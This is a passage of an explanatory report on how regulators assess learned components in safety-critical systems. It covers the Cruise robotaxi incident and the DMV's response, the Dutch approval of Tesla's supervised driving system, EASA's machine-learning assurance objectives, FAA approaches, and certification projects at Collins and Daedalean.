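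Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed it video only up to the car's first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. Cruise said that it had played the whole video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.

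The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself". Internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings with officials, and nobody told those officials about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive officials in those meetings. This explanation is less reassuring than it may sound, because officials should not have to spot the most important fact about a crash in a video on a bad connection.

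Cruise's written reports had the same omission. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted giving a false report. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its normal response to a side impact was to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that response. The van company's monitor also responds to most problems by pulling over, so an assessor could use the crash to raise the defeater "The van may move while someone is underneath." To answer it, the company would need a way to detect a person under the van, or a rule that the van stays still after a collision until someone has checked underneath. Clear-weather tests of the camera would not be enough, and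 neither would a million miles without an injury.

The UN draft takes the second approach and keeps the vehicle stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The carmakers object that in many parts of the United States an agent may not arrive for some time. A stationary van in a fast lane can cause another crash, but Cruise's car was more dangerous after its first stop than before it, so the company should have to show that moving is safe.

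The case also shows that a regulator can act without statistical proof that a company's crash rate exceeds a limit. The DMV had evidence of a specific dangerous behaviour that could recur in any Cruise car with the same software, and it had a reason to distrust the company's account. Either should be enough to stop a fleet while someone investigates.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

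The second dispute concerns a driver assistance system, not an ADS. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes on city streets and motorways, but a person must watch the road, take over when necessary and remain responsible for the driving. Such systems fall under UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force on 22 September 2024, according to the text on EUR-Lex (2024). Regulation 185 does not apply, and Tesla did not have to show that its cars can drive safely without supervision.

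The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in 2026. Tesla had said in November 2025 that it would show compliance with Regulation 171 where it could, and seek exemptions for functions the regulation did not yet cover. EU law allows exemptions for new technology if test results show at least an equivalent level of safety. Such an approval initially applies only in the country that grants it. Other member states may accept it on their own roads, and they vote on whether to authorise it throughout the EU.

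Sweden's objection matters because the exemption procedure, unlike ordinary type approval, lets other countries decide whether to accept an approval before it covers the whole EU. The Dutch authority has assessed the system in more detail than an outside critic could, which is a reason to take its conclusion seriously. But the safety data behind the approval are undisclosed, so independent researchers cannot tell whether that conclusion follows from the evidence. Tesla may have good reasons to protect details of its software, though those reasons do not extend to crash counts, distances and driving conditions. Without these data, the public has only the word of Tesla and the authority that the system improves safety.

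Even full crash data would need careful interpretation, because they measure the software and the driver together. Suppose a supervised system makes 100 errors per million miles that would cause an injury if nobody intervened, and drivers fail to correct one in a thousand. These errors would then cause 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, far below the vans' limit. If drivers come to trust the system and fail to correct one in a hundred, the rate rises to 1.0 with no change to the software. Without a supervising driver, the same software would cause 100 injury crashes per million miles.

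An authority that approves driver assistance therefore needs data on how attentive drivers remain after months of use, including how quickly they respond to the system's mistakes. If the same maker later applied for approval of an ADS, the recorded errors and corrections would be valuable evidence, but the low crash rate would not, because it depended on human drivers, whom the ADS would replace.

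## How aviation authorities assess learned components

To get aircraft software approved, a company usually agrees on a plan with the authority and then shows that it has met a fixed list of development objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. It does not usually write a free-form safety argument. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept DO-178C, an international standard from 2011, as the list of objectives. Engineers still analyse how each system on the aircraft could fail, and the worst effect they find determines the software's level.

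| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew and possibly injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor, with slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Higher levels also require stricter tests. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. No practical amount of testing can show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so authorities rely on these requirements instead.

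These coverage tests reveal very little about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron contributes to every output, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A network that finds runways in camera images could pass the coverage tests with a single runway photograph.

### Credit for a record in service

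DO-178C lets a company use product service history, the record of the same software in earlier use, to fill gaps in its development evidence. The company has to show that the software is as safe as if it had met every objective. The authority considers whether the record covers the same version, whether pilots used the software in a similar way and in similar conditions, and whether people reliably reported problems. The record must also be long enough for the software's level, although the standard sets no minimum number of hours.

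Suppose a company sells a runway detector that outlines the runway on the pilots' display during the approach. It flies on 100 business jets, each making 500 two-hour flights a year. DO-178C does not translate its levels into failure rates, but the usual limit for a system failure with major effects is one in 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit, the jets would have to fly 300,000 hours without such a failure, which would take three years. If the company retrains the detector every six months, each version flies only 50,000 hours, a sixth of the required total.

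Combining the versions' operating records is as hard to justify as it was for the vans' retrained detector. The company could use the two-variable calculation described for the vans' updates, but it would first have to defend its confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

The record may also omit failures, because a pilot who can see the runway has little reason to report that the display did not outline it. If the company later connects the detector to the autopilot, years of use as a display will be weak evidence for that new use, as with Tesla's supervised system.

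### EASA's levels and building blocks

EASA has been writing objectives designed for learned components. The main text is its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper that companies can use until there are binding rules. It classifies systems by how they share work with people. At Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system makes decisions or acts under a person's oversight. At Level 3, advanced automation, people have little or no chance to intervene in real time. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for systems that process information without any link to a decision.

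A detector that only draws an outline for the pilots would be Level 1. It would be Level 2 if it steered the aircraft while a pilot could override it, and Level 3 if it landed an aircraft with nobody aboard. These levels are separate from the letters in DO-178C, which depend on the harm a failure could cause.

EASA's framework has four building blocks:

- Trustworthiness analysis establishes what the system is for and examines its safety, security and ethical effects.
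- AI assurance covers how the company develops the learned component, and whether engineers can explain its behaviour.
- Human factors covers what pilots or controllers need to understand, and how they and the system handle errors.
- Safety risk mitigation adds protection against risks that remain, for example because nobody can fully explain the network.

Learning assurance is the largest part of AI assurance. The concept paper defines it as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished component must meet its requirements and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities", meaning that it also works on new inputs and slightly altered ones.

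Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and checking it, so the diagram becomes a W.

### Taking a runway detector through the process

Suppose the company's display needs level C assurance and works only in daylight. The table lists the steps and the evidence due at each. The codes are EASA's labels for some of its objectives, as described by Bezzecchi and colleagues and in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025).

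| Step | What the company does | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identifies the users, their tasks and the operating conditions | Description of users and tasks (CO-01, CO-02); safety assessment |
| Requirements | Decides what the detector must achieve and in which conditions | Performance requirements; a detailed list of conditions |
| Data | Collects, labels and divides the images | Data quality requirements and checks against them (DM-07, DM-08) |
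| Training | Trains candidate models and chooses one | Record of the tools and settings (LM-03) |
| Model verification | Tests the chosen model on independent images | Performance measures and results (LM-02, LM-05); limits on error with new images (LM-04) |
| Implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer | Proof that conversion did not make it worse (LM-06) |
| Integration | Tests the detector with the camera, display and pilots | Results against the original requirements |

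The sequence resembles AMLAS, the method the vans' developers used for stop signs, but EASA gives "operational design domain" (ODD) a different meaning. EASA calls the conditions in which the whole system operates the "operational domain" and reserves ODD for the conditions the learned component has to handle. The operational domain here might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 km of visibility. The detector's ODD would add the angle of the sun, dirt on the lens, the condition of the runway markings and the runway's width in pixels.

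That detail matters because, in EASA's words, the ODD provides "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". If it lists low sun and worn markings, a reviewer can ask how many images show both. If the company forgot to list runways partly covered by snow, the images could satisfy every data requirement without showing any such runway. The ODD also determines which inputs count as unfamiliar, so it affects how the display responds to them.

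LM-04, which calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", is the most mathematical objective. It asks how much worse the detector could be on new images than in its tests. One standard bound holds with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(M/0.05) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent images, and M is the number of models the company could have chosen using those images. Suppose the detector misses the runway in 1% of 10,000 test images. If the company chose its model before looking at the images, M is 1 and the true miss rate is at most 2.2%. If it tried 20 models on the images and kept the best, the true rate is at most 2.7%.

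The bound becomes useless if the company applies it in this form to its training images. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and training could have chosen any of them. With 10,000 images, the formula then gives an upper limit on the error rate of more than 3,000%. The company therefore needs independent test images to meet this objective.

The images also have to be independent. If the 10,000 images come from 200 approaches, the sun may spoil all 50 images from one approach. Treating each approach as a single observation reduces n to 200 and raises the limit from 2.2% to 9.7%. Sharper formulas give lower limits when errors are rare, but they also assume independence. The approaches must also resemble those the jets will fly, so a limit calculated from desert airports does not apply to Norway.

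Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a mixture of tests and theory as the usual way to meet LM-04, and EASA has funded research into practical methods. An assessor still has to judge whether 2.2% is low enough for this display and whether the images justify the calculation.

Engineers and pilots need different explanations of a learned component's output. Engineers might use a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. If it shows that a runway detector relies on the approach lights, they should test the detector at airports where the lights are off. Pilots need something simpler, such as a clear sign that the detector has found no runway.

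### What EASA expects after entry into service

EASA wants systems to record data for three purposes: monitoring safe use, supporting the company's continuous safety assessment, and investigating accidents and incidents. These purposes require different recordings. An investigator mainly needs data from the minutes before the accident, while continuous assessment also requires data from ordinary landing approaches.

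In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour. For the runway detector, data drift might occur if airports replace old runway lights with LEDs that look different on camera.

The runway company can measure performance more easily than most makers of learned components because runways don't move. After each landing, it can use the aircraft's recorded position to calculate where the runway should have appeared in each image, much as the vans use their map of stop signs. Suppose the detector failed to find the runway in time on 2% of test approaches. The jets make about 4,200 approaches a month, so the company should expect about 84 failures a month. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 20, so the company would notice within a month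 if the rate doubled and the count rose to about 168. Sorting the failures by airport would show whether the new lights were responsible.

This resembles a dynamic safety case, except that the measurement checks an assumption in the company's safety assessment instead of a claim in a published argument. An aviation authority can also act on the result by issuing an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator to correct a fault in the equipment, restrict the equipment's use or stop using it.

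### The European rules in 2026

The concept paper is guidance, so EASA applies it to individual projects through special conditions. A rulemaking task will replace this arrangement. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling. The task must also bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act.

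EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to publish it in 2026, but it had not done so by September.

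The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems and two further techniques, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards). Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the W because there may be no fixed set of labelled images to inspect. The data depend partly on what the system tried during training, so a reviewer would also have to examine the simulator and the rewards.

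Companies also need an agreed way to meet the objectives. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first issue limited to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. That issue covers nothing above level C and leaves out human factors and information security.

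The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. EASA had already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support the new rules. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target date of June 2027 for a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning.

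### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) tells developers to use existing aviation requirements where they are adequate and to start with low-risk applications. It also says to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", so that responsibility stays with the designer. This is a reason not to license a network the way authorities license pilots, with a test and a minimum number of flying hours.

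The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation, and calls for different assurance methods for each. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will cover only fixed models. If the runway detector kept learning in service, for example, the version in the air would no longer be the one the FAA had assessed. After a year, the 100 jets might also carry 100 different detectors, and a good record on one would provide little evidence about another. The company can still collect images from the fleet, retrain the model on the ground and submit the result as a new version.

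The roadmap does not set detailed certification rules. An applicant agrees with the FAA on a method for its own project, and they record it in a document called an issue paper. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six properties that applicants should turn into requirements:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the correct answers in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions
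- the error to expect in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

All of these except the last describe the finished model. The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it focuses on how a company develops the model instead of evaluating what the company installs. That concern is reasonable, because two teams can follow the same process and train detectors of very different quality. But the FAA's list also has gaps. A detector could score well on every property if all the test images were mislabeled, which is the kind of mistake that process objectives are meant to catch.

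The FAA also funds research into new methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates existing ways to verify learned components, and a report published a month later develops an alternative to fixed objectives.

### Two projects with learned components

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, has a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company chose it as a trial because a bad recommendation would have only minor effects, which puts the network at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the project shows that existing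 processes can certify machine learning. The issue paper is good evidence that the FAA will accept such a method, but agreeing on a method comes before approving a product that has met its requirements.

The altitude network is also unusually easy to check, because it replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. Engineers can run both on the same flights and compare their outputs, but they cannot do this for runway recognition because no conventional algorithm exists for that task.

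Daedalean, a Swiss company, needs level C approval for its system, which uses cameras and machine learning to detect other aircraft. The system has versions for helicopters and for aeroplanes (PilotEye, which Daedalean began with the avionics maker Avidyne). The FAA and EASA have been assessing the system at the same time, so that each can validate the other's work. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June 2025 that the authorities had completed two of four audits and that certification should follow by the end of the year. That October, AOPA, the American pilots' association, wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

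The first two audits in this sequence normally cover the plans and the development work. The third covers verification, where a learned component differs most from ordinary software, so more than half the difficulty may remain after the first two.

### Fixed objectives or an argued case

Fixed objectives place the same demands on every applicant, let an auditor see which ones an applicant has missed, and let two authorities accept each other's findings because they used the same list. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common list, companies may have to certify each product twice, which could make some useful systems too expensive to build. Bezzecchi and both colleagues work for manufacturers that would pay for the duplication, but the same cost would fall on a small company with a good safety product. A free-form argument also depends more on the skill of its writer and assessor,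 and it risks the confirmation bias that critics of safety cases describe.

The weakness of a list of objectives is that it relies on the assumption that good development leads to safe behaviour. Decades of flying support that assumption for ordinary software, but learned components have no comparable history, so nobody knows whether a team that meets every data objective will reliably produce a safe detector.

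The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) argues for three properties. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what the aircraft needs. Correctness means that the system behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system not required by the definition causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as another route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit, though the report is not FAA policy.

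Paul and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. They assume level A, the most severe, because their earlier example had only minor consequences and did not test the method hard enough. They connect details such as training data and robustness to the hazards of the whole aircraft, and state the assumptions behind each step. Innocuity looks especially difficult to argue because the weights that recognise the centre line may also respond to a crack in the concrete. An engineer may be unable to remove that response separately, as they could remove a function that no requirement covers from ordinary code.

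The two approaches overlap because EASA specifies what a company must show but mostly leaves the method open. A company that submits a bound of 2.2% under LM-04 still has to argue that its images are independent and representative, and that 2.2% is safe enough. Fixed objectives work well for tasks with a clear right answer, such as keeping test images separate or confirming that the aircraft runs the approved version. For other questions, the authority should ask for a written argument, because a completed checklist doesn't show the company's reasoning.

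An argued case matters most at levels A and B, where EASA does not yet accept learned components and the industry has not agreed on any objectives for them. Suppose an aircraft has three cameras, each with its own network, and each camera and network together lose the centre line once in 1,000 landings. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion landings. If low sun causes just 1% of each camera's failures and always blinds all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 landings, 10,000 times as often. Aviation safety assessments already look for shared causes, such as a common power supply. For learned components, they would also have to consider shared training images, because three networks trained without images of runways in low sun may all make the same mistake.
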